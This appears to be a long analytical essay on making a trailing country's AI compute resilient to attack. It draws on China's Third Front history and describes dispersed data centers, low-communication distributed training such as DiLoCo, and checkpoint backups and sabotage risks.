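The often-quoted figure of 40% overstates how much investment the program redirected, because the interior would have received some of the money anyway. *China's security fears and the Cold War economy* (Batson 2020), a review of Meyskens's book, puts the targeted provinces' share of national investment at around 50% during the campaign and 30% or less before and after it. The program therefore redirected roughly 20% of the country's investment, which is still a huge amount for a poor country to spend on protection against a possible war.

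### What it cost

Hiding factories in the mountains made them expensive to build and awkward to run. Many projects cost several times their budget and finished years late, according to Fan and Zou. Naughton's 1988 article mentions a bearing factory in Gansu, 80 kilometers from the nearest city, that had trucked in drinking water ever since the water there turned out to be contaminated. The steelworks at Jiuquan, also in Gansu, produced 620,000 tonnes of pig iron in 1985 but only 5,900 tonnes of steel.

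The No. 2 Auto Works had its workshops in several valleys. It made very few trucks there and eventually moved to Wuhan, a major city, according to Naughton's *The “Third Front” after Sixty Years* (2024). A military electronics base in Guizhou ran into such difficulties that it moved many of its firms to the suburbs of the provincial capital and others to Shenzhen on the coast.

The rest of the economy lost more than money, because the program also took many of China's best workers and most sophisticated machines. At the country's only real car factory, in Changchun, the top workers competed for places at the new plant in the mountains. Naughton points out that their skills were worth much more than a count of people and machines would suggest. A trailing country with a few hundred excellent AI engineers should worry that dispersing its computing clusters would similarly take them away from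 other work.

Fear of an imminent war also led managers to rush construction. The poor workmanship took years to repair, so projects often finished later than they would have at a normal pace. About 2,100 workers died building the railway from Chengdu to Kunming. Builders had to redo many sections to fix design errors, and China abandoned about a quarter of the original route when it later modernized the line.

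In 1982, a Chinese economist complained that the country had wasted 100 billion yuan, about half of the 205 billion it is thought to have invested. Two years later, a government review found that only 48% of the projects were worth developing further. Both judgments are about commercial value after the threat had faded, and a spare arms factory can be worth having in a war even if it loses money in peacetime.

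If the redirected 20% of investment produced half as much as it would have on the coast, China lost a tenth of the return on all its investment for as long as the campaign lasted. The one-half figure is only a guess, but Naughton thought the program had certainly done more far-reaching harm to China's development than the disruption of the Cultural Revolution.

### Disputes about its value

Most scholars agree with Naughton that the Third Front was an economic mistake. One exception is the economist Chris Bramall, who found that it raised living standards in Sichuan. Meyskens (2015), in *Third Front Railroads and Industrial Modernity in Late Maoist China*, accepts that railways on the coast might have added more to national output. But he argues that China was trying to survive a war rather than maximize output, and that it also ended up with railways that cut some journeys in the west from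 days to hours.

Jingting Fan and Ben Zou tried to measure the Third Front's lasting economic effects by comparing 73 prefectures (areas of about 4 million people each) within the region, some with many Third Front plants and some with few. It is usually hard to tell whether factories made a place richer, because governments may have put them in places that were already promising. The Third Front largely avoids this problem because planners chose sites for their steep terrain and nearby railways.

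Places with more plants later had more private manufacturing. For each extra 1% of local workers employed in large plants in 1985, the share working in private manufacturing two decades later was 2.1 percentage points higher, a large difference given the average of 2.7%. Private firms there were also about 10% more productive. New businesses nearby seem to have gained skills, suppliers and customers from the plants.

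The same study found a likely loss for China as a whole. The region's firms were much less productive than those elsewhere, and the plants did not bring larger benefits to the poorest places, so the same money would probably have achieved more on the coast. The published version, *Industrialization from scratch* (Fan and Zou, 2021), also concludes that the program reduced regional inequality but probably made the national economy less efficient. According to the 2017 draft, the historical records are too limited for a full comparison of costs and benefits.

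These findings are more compatible than the argument over success or failure suggests, because the program could have helped Sichuan even if it hurt China as a whole. The disagreement over its military value is harder to resolve, because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union attacked. Naughton says the plants never provided concrete military benefits, and that small, half-finished factories might not have survived a nuclear war. Meyskens concedes that China may have overreacted, but sees the program as typical of the Cold War, when all the great powers spent vast sums on threats that never materialized.

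The absence of an attack proves neither that the Third Front was worthless nor that it kept China safe. The program's secrecy weakens the argument that it showed China's resolve to fight a long war. A rival has to know about preparations to be impressed by them, and the government kept the Third Front so secret that the *People's Daily* didn't mention it until 1978.

The construction dates are the best evidence on protection, and they suggest that much of the rail network was ready only after the worst of the danger had passed. Meyskens finds that workers had finished only one of the major railways before 1970, and that more than half were not running until after 1973. The danger of a Soviet attack had seemed greatest in 1969, and relations with the United States improved sharply in 1972. He adds that even poor railways might have been of some use, as they had been in the Korean War.

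### Computing is easier to spread out

A truck factory split among several valleys has to haul heavy parts between them, whereas data centers can exchange data cheaply by fiber. At 100 gigabits per second, copying a 10-terabyte checkpoint to another site takes about 13 minutes, whether the site is 100 kilometers away or 2,000. A signal takes about 20 milliseconds to go 2,000 kilometers and back, which hardly matters for most experiments or for a chatbot's answers, but training a single model across distant sites is much harder.

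Researchers don't have to move either. Engineers at the No. 2 Auto Works had to live in the mountains, but AI researchers can use a cluster in Gansu from Beijing. The local staff is small. At an assumed 50 people per site, 24 sites would need 1,200 employees, compared with about 500 at Microsoft's Fairwater 1. The hard part would be finding enough technicians who can maintain high-density cooling and networks and are willing to live in remote places.

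Repairs would also be slower, because a small site can't keep a spare of everything or a specialist in every type of equipment. Smuggled chips make repairs harder still because they come without the manufacturer's support. China could place shared repair depots within a few hours' drive of several sites, but an attack on a depot would slow repairs at every site it served.

Electricity is the biggest constraint on where the sites can go. A gigawatt divided among 24 sites is about 42 megawatts each, which many local grids could supply. Each site would also need smaller transformers than a giant campus does, and these are usually quicker to get. But each site needs its own connection, backup generators and cooling. Giving every site a second power line, 20 kilometers long at an assumed $1 million per kilometer, would cost $480 million, or about 2% of the $24 billion cost of a gigawatt of American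 buildings and chips. Finding 24 places where the second line leads to a different power station would be harder than paying for the lines.

The Third Front took working machines out of coastal plants. If the government were patient, China could disperse its AI chips with less disruption by leaving its present chips where they are and sending new ones to new sites. AI chips last about five years, so even if the total never grew, most of the compute would be at the new sites within three years. Mao's planners did not have this option, because steel mills last for decades.

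China's interior also offers less protection than it did in 1964. Mao's planners could hope that mountains and distance would protect factories from bombers with simple navigation. Modern missiles and stealth bombers can find a fixed site almost anywhere, though a longer flight over defended territory still gives the defender more time to react. For an AI program, having many separate sites is therefore more important than putting them all deep inland.

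### China's western data centers

China is already building data centers in some of the old Third Front provinces, mainly for economic reasons. In February 2022, the government launched Eastern Data, Western Computing, a program to send work from the crowded eastern cities to places with more land, cooler weather and plenty of wind, solar or hydroelectric power. The government also wants to bring investment to poorer regions. Jobs that need an instant response stay in the east, while storage, backups and large computing jobs can go west.

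The program has eight national hubs. Four are in Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and Inner Mongolia, and a fifth covers Chengdu and Chongqing. All of these except Inner Mongolia were core Third Front regions, and the railways, dams and power stations built in that era helped industry develop there. But officials chose the hubs mostly for power and land, and their large data centers sit on the surface, unlike the Third Front's cave factories.

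Security has become a more explicit motive for China's regional policy since then. In July 2024, Communist Party leaders promised to "develop China’s strategic hinterland and ensure backup plans for key industries". The South China Morning Post reports that some observers call this the "new third front". They think it may be partly military but is mainly a response to American technology controls and to foreign efforts to stop relying on Chinese suppliers. The passage is about industry in general, but such a plan could easily include data centers.

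The western program has had trouble finding enough customers. In July 2025, Reuters reported that many of China's new data centers were running at only 20 to 30% of capacity. Local governments had built faster than demand grew, and some companies preferred to keep their computing close to their offices. Demand for AI has risen a great deal since then, so the figure may well be out of date.

Idle capacity wastes money in peacetime but can replace capacity lost in an attack. In principle, a network that uses 30% of its capacity could lose 70% of its sites and still carry the same load. But much of China's unused capacity probably consists of ordinary processors and older AI chips, which can keep websites and payments running but are much less useful for training a leading model. The best chips are scarce, so few of them are likely to be idle.

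The program also concentrates data centers more than is ideal for surviving bombing. It steers construction into ten clusters, six of them in the west, because neighboring sites can share power lines, fiber and staff. If the clusters had equal compute and each depended on a single main grid connection, an attacker who cut six connections would leave only 40% of the compute running, no matter how many buildings there were. The clusters presumably have more than one connection each, but planners should give the number of independent power supplies priority over the number of data centers.

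China could disperse its AI chips among data centers it already has. Its 24 gigawatts of data center capacity are spread over more than 1,000 facilities, an average of roughly 24 megawatts each. The government could choose a few dozen that already have separate power supplies, upgrade their cooling and send them a share of each year's new AI chips. This would be far cheaper and faster than building the Third Front was, and ordinary customers could use the buildings in the meantime.

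The main drawback would be a limit on the size of the largest cluster. By ChinaTalk's figures, a 42-megawatt site has room for about 16,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, which is enough for most experiments and for serving a great many users. But a training run on more than 100,000 chips would need at least six or seven such sites working together.

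## Training one model across distant sites

A large training run usually occupies one campus, because its chips have to exchange results constantly. If six or seven ordinary data centers could train a model together, a trailing power could scatter its chips and still build a leading model. Google has trained small models this way, and the main open questions are how much compute the method wastes and whether a training run would survive an attack.

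### Why ordinary training needs fast links

In each training step, the chips run a batch of text through the model and calculate a gradient, a list of small changes to the weights that would improve the model's predictions. A rule called the optimizer then updates the weights. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, took about 235,000 steps, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

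Several sites can share the work by splitting each batch, a method called data parallelism. Each site keeps a full copy of the model and calculates a gradient from its own part of the batch. The sites then average their gradients and make the same update. With M sites, the simplest version is

g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_M) ÷ M

θ ← θ − η × g

where θ stands for the weights, g₁ to g_M are the sites' gradients, and η (the learning rate) sets the size of the step. All the copies stay identical, so the model turns out just as it would in a single cluster. But a gradient contains one number for every weight, and no site can start the next step until it has the average.

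Suppose the model has a trillion weights and each number in the gradient takes up 16 bits. Sending the gradient over a link of 100 gigabits per second takes

16,000 billion bits ÷ 100 billion bits per second = 160 seconds.

If each step's calculations take 5 seconds, the chips sit idle 97% of the time. The sites therefore need a much faster link or a way to exchange less data.

### DiLoCo: train alone, then compare

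Researchers at Google DeepMind chose to exchange less. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, let each site train by itself for hundreds of steps before it exchanged anything. The name is short for "distributed low-communication". One round works as follows:

1. Every site starts from the same weights, θ.
2. Each site trains its own copy for H steps on its own share of the data, using an ordinary optimizer (the inner optimizer). Site m ends up with the weights θ_m.
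3. Each site calculates how far its weights have moved, Δ_m = θ − θ_m. This difference is called the outer gradient.
4. The sites average their outer gradients: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M) ÷ M.
5. An outer optimizer uses the average to update the shared weights, and all the sites start again from there.

The outer optimizer has momentum, meaning that it keeps a running total v of earlier updates and continues partly in the same direction:

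v ← μ × v + Δ

θ ← θ − η × (Δ + μ × v)

The best results came with η = 0.7 and μ = 0.9. For example, if a weight starts at 2.00 and one site moves it to 1.90 and another to 1.80, the outer gradients are 0.10 and 0.20, which average 0.15. In the first round, v becomes 0.15 and the new weight is 2.00 − 0.7 × (0.15 + 0.9 × 0.15) = 1.80. A plain average of the two sites' weights would give 1.85, but the outer optimizer goes further because both sites moved the weight in the same direction.

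In DiLoCo's main experiment, eight groups of chips trained a model of 150 million weights and exchanged updates every 500 steps. The model reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 15.02, against 15.30 for data parallelism with the same compute in the same time. Ordinary training in smaller batches reached 14.72 with the same compute, but took eight times as long. DiLoCo therefore greatly reduced communication and time, but used compute less efficiently than small-batch training.

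Some of the other experiments are directly relevant to an attack. When the team randomly discarded half of the updates, perplexity rose by only 2.1%. Runs that shrank from eight groups of chips to four halfway through ended about as well as runs that grew from four to eight. Final quality depended on total compute and hardly at all on when it was available. If the same is true of large models, losing half the sites midway through a run would slow the rest of it but not spoil the work already done.

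### Sending the update in pieces

DiLoCo reduces the total amount of data sent, but all of it still has to move at once while the chips wait. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) divides the model into fragments, sends them at different times, and lets the chips keep training while a fragment is on its way. It also rounds each number in the outer gradient to 4 bits.

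Fragment p has its own place in the schedule, t_p, and the sites exchange it at every step t for which

t mod H = t_p

where "mod" means the remainder after division. With H = 100 and two fragments, the sites might exchange one at steps 100, 200 and 300, and the other at steps 150, 250 and 350. Each fragment still goes through 100 steps of local training between exchanges, but the link carries half as much at any one time.

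Rounding to 4 bits cuts the time to send a trillion-weight update over the 100-gigabit link from 160 seconds to 40. The sites also need to exchange updates only about once every hundred steps, or every 500 seconds if a step takes 5. Each link carries more data when there are more than two sites. If eight sites average their updates in a ring, each link carries 1.75 times the size of the update, so the exchange takes 70 seconds. Spread evenly over the 500 seconds, that is 14 gigabits per second, which is modest for a connection between data centers.

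In a test on a model with a billion weights, the method reached the same final prediction error as ordinary training, with the sites exchanging 1/400 as much data. The team estimated that the run would take about 9 hours over a 1-gigabit link, compared with 1,097 hours for ordinary training. The largest model tested had 4 billion weights, and the tests usually used only two groups of chips, so the trillion-weight example goes far beyond what the team tried.

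### Decoupled DiLoCo

Both versions of DiLoCo still make every site wait for the slowest one, and a failed site can stop the run. In April 2026, Google published a version without these weaknesses, which *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail.

The chips form independent groups called learners, each of which has its own copy of the model and never waits for the others. A separate program, the synchronizer, collects one fragment at a time from the learners, applies the outer optimizer and sends the result back. It needs updates from only a minimum number of learners, called the quorum, which can be as low as one. If time allows, it waits slightly longer so that more learners can take part.

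Learners that have done more work count for more in the average. The weight given to each is

tokens × (tokens ÷ steps)

where tokens are the small chunks of text it has processed since the last exchange. A learner that has lost some of its chips gets through less text at each step, so its influence shrinks.

The short wait improved results in a test with two generations of Google chips running at different speeds. The average score on text benchmarks was 54.4 when the synchronizer waited for all eight learners, 51.4 with a quorum of one and no extra wait, and 55.3 with a quorum of one and the wait. Being able to mix chips would help China, whose sites probably have both smuggled Nvidia chips and Huawei chips, though chips from different makers may be harder to combine than two generations from the same maker.

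Google also tried the system over real distances, training a model of 12 billion weights with eight learners in four regions of the United States, connected by links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports that this was more than 20 times faster than conventional methods, but acknowledges that the comparison is somewhat contrived, because anyone planning a large conventional run would arrange much faster links. A more useful result is that the scattered learners ran about as fast as learners in a single data center.

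The models were about as good as conventionally trained ones. The Gemma models in Google's tests averaged 64.1% on benchmarks, against 64.4% with ordinary training. The largest model in the quality comparisons had 9 billion weights, about a hundredth as many as the model in the bandwidth example. Rounding updates to 4 bits again did almost no harm, but rounding to 2 bits raised the prediction error by 32%, so there is little left to gain from rounding.

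### Random failures and destroyed sites

To study reliability, the team simulated clusters far larger than any it could use. It assumed that each chip fails once a year on average, which is a deliberately harsh assumption. The time between failures somewhere in the cluster is then

one year ÷ number of chips.

With 2.4 million chips, one fails every 13 seconds. The table shows the simulated goodput, the share of the cluster's time spent on useful training steps.

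| Learners | Goodput with 150,000 chips | Goodput with 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary training) | 88% | 40% |
| 2 | 94% | 54% |
| 4 | 96% | 73% |
| 8 | 98% | 80% |
| 16 | 99% | 86% |

The column for 2.4 million chips has little relevance to a trailing power, since a run that size would have taken roughly all of China's AI compute at the end of 2025. At 150,000 chips, which is closer to a large Chinese run, eight learners raise goodput from 88% to 98%. Google's announcement shows a bigger gap because it compares eight learners, at 88%, with an older form of training, at 27%, that stops completely whenever a chip fails.

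An attack would differ greatly from these simulations, in which chips fail at random and later come back. A missile could permanently destroy an eighth of the chips, and an attacker might knock out several sites within the same hour. Google also ran tests closer to an attack, in which whole learners dropped out and training continued without them, but those learners later rejoined.

The design should also cope with the permanent loss of some sites, though the run would take longer. Suppose a 100-day run on eight equal sites loses three of them on day 50. The second half of the work then takes 80 days instead of 50, so the run finishes a month late. If the run were on a single campus, losing that campus would stop training until the country found or built another cluster. The government would need to keep copies of each site's training data elsewhere, because each site trains on its own share.

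A training run could also bring in replacement chips. In another experiment, Google started with four learners and at times added up to twelve more, which cut the training time by 38% without making the model worse. A new learner copies the current model from a healthy one while the others keep training. After an attack, a government could likewise move chips that normally serve users to an interrupted run.

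### Keeping the synchronizer alive

Decoupled DiLoCo removes the need for any particular learner but adds a synchronizer that all of them depend on. Google runs the synchronizer on ordinary processors, which are cheaper and more reliable than AI chips, and splits it into as many parts as there are learners. If a learner fails, its part of the synchronizer keeps running. This protects against broken chips, but a bomb could destroy both a learner and its part of the synchronizer if they are in the same building.

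The fallback is to restart from a checkpoint. The system regularly saves the state of the synchronizer and the learners without pausing training. Google's simulations cover failures of the learners' chips, so they don't measure how quickly the run would recover from losing the synchronizer.

Protecting the synchronizer should be fairly easy, though. For a trillion-weight model, the shared weights and the outer optimizer's momentum take up about 8 terabytes at 32 bits per number, so a country could keep standby copies at several sites, away from the AI chips. If every copy were lost, engineers could start a new synchronizer from the nearly up-to-date model on any surviving learner, losing only the momentum and a little recent progress. It would be harder to ensure that, if two groups of sites lost contact, they didn't each start their own synchronizer and train the model in different directions.

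Sites can also do without one by averaging their models in random pairs, a method tested in *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (Hewa Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026). With eight sites, one round of pairing leaves about 43% of the disagreement between the models (measured as squared distance), and repeated rounds keep it small. If a link fails, the models drift slightly further apart, but training continues. In tests on models of up to about a billion weights, training progress was comparable to DiLoCo's, and in some cases nearly identical. The method suits a country that expects to lose sites without warning, but it has been tested much less than Google's system.

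None of these designs protects against a site that sends bad updates. Averaging spreads every site's work to all the others, so corrupted code at one site could gradually damage the whole model. Google's system can log a run in enough detail to repeat it exactly. A government that suspected sabotage could use such a log to repeat part of the training elsewhere and compare the results, though this would take some compute.

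### How much compute it wastes

Estimates of the efficiency loss range from almost nothing to about a third of the compute at eight sites. The higher figure comes from Epoch AI's reading of *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), a study of how DiLoCo behaves as models grow. Going from one site to eight had the same effect as having 1.5 times less compute. If the loss grows by the same factor each time the number of sites multiplies by eight, the compute needed for a given result rises by

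M^0.195

for M sites. This gives Epoch AI's own extrapolation of a sixfold increase at 10,000 sites. The table applies it to smaller numbers.

| Sites in one run | Compute needed, compared with one site | Effective share of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.14 times | 87% |
| 4 | 1.31 times | 76% |
| 8 | 1.5 times | 67% |
| 16 | 1.72 times | 58% |
| 24 | 1.86 times | 54% |

Google's 2026 results look much better, with hardly any difference at eight learners. This may be partly because benchmark scores are noisy and a model trained with a third less compute may score only slightly lower. Google also improved the way it combines updates, and it finds that DiLoCo compares better with ordinary training as models get larger. However, its small test models were slightly worse with 16 learners than with 4. According to Google's paper, an independent study, *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*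 (2025), found that its version of DiLoCo did worse than ordinary training.

Eight 42-megawatt sites, each with about 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips, would have some 128,000 chips but would train a model only about as fast as a single cluster of 85,000. Losing a third of its training capacity would be painful for a country short of chips. But the loss applies only while the sites are training one model together, and most of a developer's research compute may go to smaller experiments.

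Planners can reduce the loss by using fewer, larger learners. For example, they could link 24 sites into four groups of six neighbors, with fast fiber inside each group and DiLoCo between the groups. By the formula, the run would then need 1.31 times the compute instead of 1.86 times. But destroying one site would interrupt the other five in its group until they could restart without it.

### Dedicated fiber

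Distant sites can train in the ordinary way and avoid the loss if the links between them are fast enough. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a design for a 10-gigawatt run in the eastern United States. The design uses 23 sites (the article's subtitle mentions "a dozen"), each beside a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare.

A 4,800-kilometer fiber ring joins the sites. The model has 72 trillion weights, and each training step takes about 5 seconds. Epoch AI limited the exchange of gradients between sites to 250 milliseconds, or 5% of a step. A signal takes 24 milliseconds to go around the ring, and sending the gradients takes roughly another 190 milliseconds if each link carries 6 petabits (6 million gigabits) per second. The total is within the limit, so the exchange would add at most 5 days to a 100-day run.

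Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, including $290 million to lay the cable and $120 million for switches. That is less than 1% of the cost of the data center buildings, and the chips would cost about another $150 billion. The design is theoretical, and it leaves out the already hard problems of coordinating the chips inside each site.

The links for a trillion-weight model would be far easier to build. They would have to carry about 70 terabits per second, which two pairs of optical fibers could do under Epoch AI's assumptions. At Epoch AI's price of roughly $60,000 per kilometer, a new 2,000-kilometer cable would cost $120 million, or half a percent of the $24 billion that a gigawatt of American buildings and chips costs. If DiLoCo wasted a third of the chips at the same sites, the loss would be nearly $5 billion.

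Epoch AI nevertheless expects companies to build bigger single campuses first. A long network adds points of failure, complicates the software and requires permits in many places. A single campus can also run future training methods that need more communication. Epoch AI thinks companies will spread a run over several sites mainly when they can't get enough power in one place, which it expects above about 10 gigawatts. Those companies don't expect to be bombed, and a trailing power that does might accept the drawbacks of several sites at about 1 gigawatt.

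Nobody can guard 4,800 kilometers of fiber-optic cable, and ordinary training stops as soon as a site can't exchange its gradients. If the sites are connected in a ring, data can still travel the other way around after one cut, though more slowly, but a second cut splits the network in two.

The sensible plan is therefore to train in the ordinary way over dedicated fiber and switch to DiLoCo over whatever links remain after an attack. DiLoCo can take over partway through a run. In the 2023 experiments, the model was usually trained conventionally for 24,000 steps before the switch, and the prediction error rose only briefly. Those models were tiny, so a country would have to rehearse the switch on a large one before relying on it.

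### How good the links have to be

In *A Link Budget for Learning What Multi Datacenter Training Needs*, Reddy (November 2026) simulated training over 1,000 kilometers of fiber. The results suggest that DiLoCo can work over a connection that is far from perfect. Sending 5 bits per number instead of 16 let each wavelength of light carry 3.0 times as many updates, or about 158 billion numbers per second. At that rate, a trillion-weight update takes just over 6 seconds on a single wavelength, and one fiber can carry dozens of wavelengths.

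Telecom companies normally design such links to work 99.999% of the time. In Reddy's main test, a site could miss 2% of the exchanges, equivalent to two days in a 100-day run, with little harm. Missing 10% raised the prediction error by 2 to 4%, and missing about a quarter in long outages raised it by 16%. A short outage for repairs would therefore do little harm, but a site that stayed offline for weeks would do better to rejoin with a fresh copy of the model.

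The exact figures are weak evidence, because every test was simulated and the main one used a model with only 22,000 weights. A short run on a language model with 70 million weights tolerated even rougher updates, but it ended long before training was complete. Reddy also found that errors in a few critical bits could ruin a run, so receivers have to check each block of data and discard damaged ones.

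### Training runs that have used several sites

Large labs already train single models across more than one data center, though they rarely disclose the distances. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) lists OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among several nearby buildings, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia tested training a model with 340 billion weights across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. Microsoft plans a network that would let its Fairwater site and data centers in other regions train models together.

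These examples show that ordinary training can span more than one building and, in Nvidia's test, different parts of the country. But training across two sites is much easier than across eight, and neighboring buildings give little protection against an attack on the area. The companies wanted more power and more chips, so they had no reason to test what happens when a site is lost.

Small startups have trained models across much greater distances, but with far less compute. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on computers on several continents connected by the ordinary internet. The computers worked independently for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 7 minutes exchanging updates, so they were waiting 16% of the time. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest runs of this kind had used about a thousandth as much compute as the leading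 models.

In June 2025 the developers of a system called DiLoCoX made a bigger claim, which the newsletter Import AI (2025) covered. They said they could train a model of 107 billion weights over links of 1 gigabit per second, 357 times faster than with ordinary exchanges and with a negligible loss of quality. The size of the model is more important than the speedup, because it is over ten times that of Google's largest quality test. Nearly any method would be much faster than ordinary exchanges over such a link, since sending 107 billion 16-bit numbers takes almost half an hour at every step.

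It is unclear whether any Chinese lab has trained a leading model across distant sites. The main methods are public, so China would not have to invent them, but it would need engineers who can run them on 100,000 chips. Experience with a 12-billion-parameter model may not prepare engineers for all the faults that appear with that many chips.

### Reinforcement learning and separate experiments

Reinforcement learning is much easier to spread out. Developers use it after the main training to improve a model's reasoning. The model writes many answers to a problem, a program scores them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the better answers more likely. Writing the answers takes much of the computing time, and the machines that do it don't need to communicate with each other. They only receive the latest weights and send back a small amount of text.

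The machines generating answers don't need the latest weights. Epoch AI notes that developers often let them use a version of the model 2 to 5 updates old. The machines can therefore keep working while a full set of new weights arrives, which for the trillion-weight model still takes 160 seconds over a 100-gigabit link.

Prime Intellect used this approach for INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-weight model. More than 800 scattered machines contributed, and those writing answers used four times as much compute as those updating the weights. In a similar program, 80% of the compute could sit at small sites anywhere in the country, and losing one site would only reduce the supply of answers. The cluster that updates the weights would need the most protection. Kryś and colleagues mention a later evaluation in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though it isn't clear that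 the scattered machines were the cause.

Separate experiments at different sites need the least from the network because they don't exchange data with each other. If a link fails during an experiment, the experiment can usually still finish.

A trailing power can therefore use its sites for different kinds of work. A few large sites linked by dedicated fiber could handle the biggest training runs, while dozens of smaller sites with ordinary connections could run experiments, do reinforcement learning and serve users. The large sites would be the obvious targets, so each smaller site should have the software and data to join a DiLoCo run if the large ones are lost, and its staff should have practiced doing so.

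## Offline backups and rebuilding after an attack

A site can take over an interrupted training run only if it has a recent copy of the model, along with the data and software needed to continue. These copies cost little to store, but they can't replace lost chips, so they protect a program's completed work better than its ability to do further work.

### What a program has to restore

The table gives rough sizes for a program training a model with a trillion weights. The size of the training text is based on an assumed 30 trillion tokens at four bytes each.

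| Item | Rough size | What happens if it is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Finished weights | 2 terabytes | The developer has to train the model again |
| Full checkpoint | 12 to 14 terabytes | The run goes back to an older checkpoint or to the beginning |
| Training text | 120 terabytes | Staff spend months collecting and cleaning it again |
| Code | Under 1 terabyte | Engineers have to rewrite it |
| Experiment records | Varies widely | Researchers repeat ideas that have already failed |
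| Cluster software and settings | A few terabytes | Intact chips can't run a job |
| Staff's knowledge | Not a file | Nobody knows how to fix the next problem |

Most of a checkpoint is the optimizer's data. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TierCheck*, count 2 bytes for each weight in the working model and 12 for the optimizer. Those 12 bytes hold a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages of its recent gradients, at 4 bytes each. The total is

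(2 + 4 + 4 + 4) bytes × 1 trillion = 14 terabytes.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 840 gigabytes for a checkpoint of a model with 70 billion weights, or 12 bytes per weight. At that rate, a model with one trillion weights would need 12 terabytes. This figure excludes the working model, which software can recreate from the precise copy. Leaving out the running averages too would save more space, but *LLMTailor* (2026) warns that training can then become unstable when it resumes.

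At an assumed $50 per terabyte, disks for a 14-terabyte checkpoint cost $700.

Cluster software is easy to overlook when planning backups. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the American standards agency NIST, describes the programs that schedule jobs, check users' identities and help machines find each other on the network. If the only identity server was at a destroyed site, researchers might be unable to log in to use intact chips elsewhere.

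The staff's knowledge is the hardest thing to protect. The techniques behind AI progress are scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organization RAND. A program can have its staff write more of this down and make sure that at least two people, in different cities, understand each important system.

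### A backup routine

Most interruptions to training are ordinary faults. Meta had 466 interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3, about one every three hours. Han and colleagues therefore keep one copy of the recent training state in each machine's memory, another in a neighboring machine and a third in remote storage. The first two allow a quick restart after a small fault, but losing the whole rack destroys both. Only the remote copy helps after a bombing, and only if it is stored at another site rather than in another room.

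Sending a 14-terabyte checkpoint to a distant site takes about 19 minutes over a 100-gigabit link. If the program sent one every hour, an attack would erase at most about 80 minutes of training. At a one-gigawatt site, that much chip time is worth roughly $430,000.

The program also needs older checkpoints. It could keep hourly checkpoints for a day, daily ones for a month and weekly ones for the whole run. A 100-day run would then have 68 checkpoints, or about 950 terabytes. Disks for three sets would cost about $140,000, a tiny fraction of the $14 billion cost of the chips.

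Two of the sets can stay online at different sites, ready for a quick restart. The third should be on disconnected drives or tapes at a third site, because an intruder with administrator access could delete both online sets. Staff could update the offline set daily. Reading a checkpoint from a single hard drive at 250 megabytes per second would take almost 16 hours, so it makes sense to split each checkpoint across dozens of drives and read them all at once.

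RAND also publishes a list of controls for model weights, which recommends regular backups in secure locations and checks with hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and changing any part of the file changes the hash. The hashes and signing keys should be stored separately from the backups, because an intruder who alters a file could otherwise replace its hash as well.

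A fire in South Korea shows why staff have to practice restoring systems. In September 2025, burning batteries destroyed 96 government systems at a data center in Daejeon. TechRadar's *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way* reports that 95 of them had backups. But none had standby servers ready to take over, according to The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters*. The Asia Business Daily's *We Will Accelerate Recovery* reports that the fire disrupted 647 systems in all, and only 110 were working again a week later.

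The one destroyed system without a backup held 858 terabytes of South Korean officials' work files. An unnamed source said the system was too large to back up, according to Tom's Hardware's *South Korean government learns the importance of backups the hard way*. At $50 per terabyte, the disks for a copy would have cost about $43,000. Amazon's customers in the Gulf also lost data that they had stored in only one place.

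In a good rehearsal, the team would restart a training run on another cluster with the original site disconnected and its staff unavailable, train for a few hundred steps, and compare the results with the original run. Rehearsing every few months will reveal missing passwords or outdated software libraries before they delay a real recovery.

### When the backup contains the fault

A backup routine copies whatever the cluster produces, including errors. If someone secretly corrupts a training run, the damage spreads to every later checkpoint, and the hashes will still match because the software calculated them from files that were already corrupted.

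States have carried out this kind of sabotage before. Paganini's *Fast16* (2026) describes malware from 2005, also called Fast16, that silently altered the results of high-precision engineering software. Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026) calls it almost certainly state-sponsored and probably American, and says it was used against Iran. The security company SentinelOne, quoted in Rescana's *fast16 Malware*, found that it was meant to spread through a whole facility, so that engineers who checked a result on a second computer would get the same wrong answer.

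Research on faulty chips suggests that similar damage could go unnoticed in AI training. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) compared healthy and faulty machines and found that the training error stayed similar while the weights drifted apart. A few later fine-tuning runs were ruined. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) also found cases in which the training error looked normal but the model learned different weights and behaved differently.

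These faults were accidental, and many did little harm. *TrainSDC* (2026) notes that some errors fade as training continues while others do lasting damage, and that the largest initial errors are not always the worst. A saboteur would look for errors that persist unnoticed, which may be harder than it sounds because training tolerates so much noise.

Suppose a saboteur corrupts a 100-day run on day 20 and the team notices on day 80. The last clean checkpoint is 60 days old, so the team has lost about $460 million of chip time at a one-gigawatt site. If the team had kept only the last 30 days of checkpoints, it would have to restart from the beginning. With hourly backups, a bomb on day 80 would erase only 80 minutes of training, though it would still do more damage overall if it destroyed the chips.

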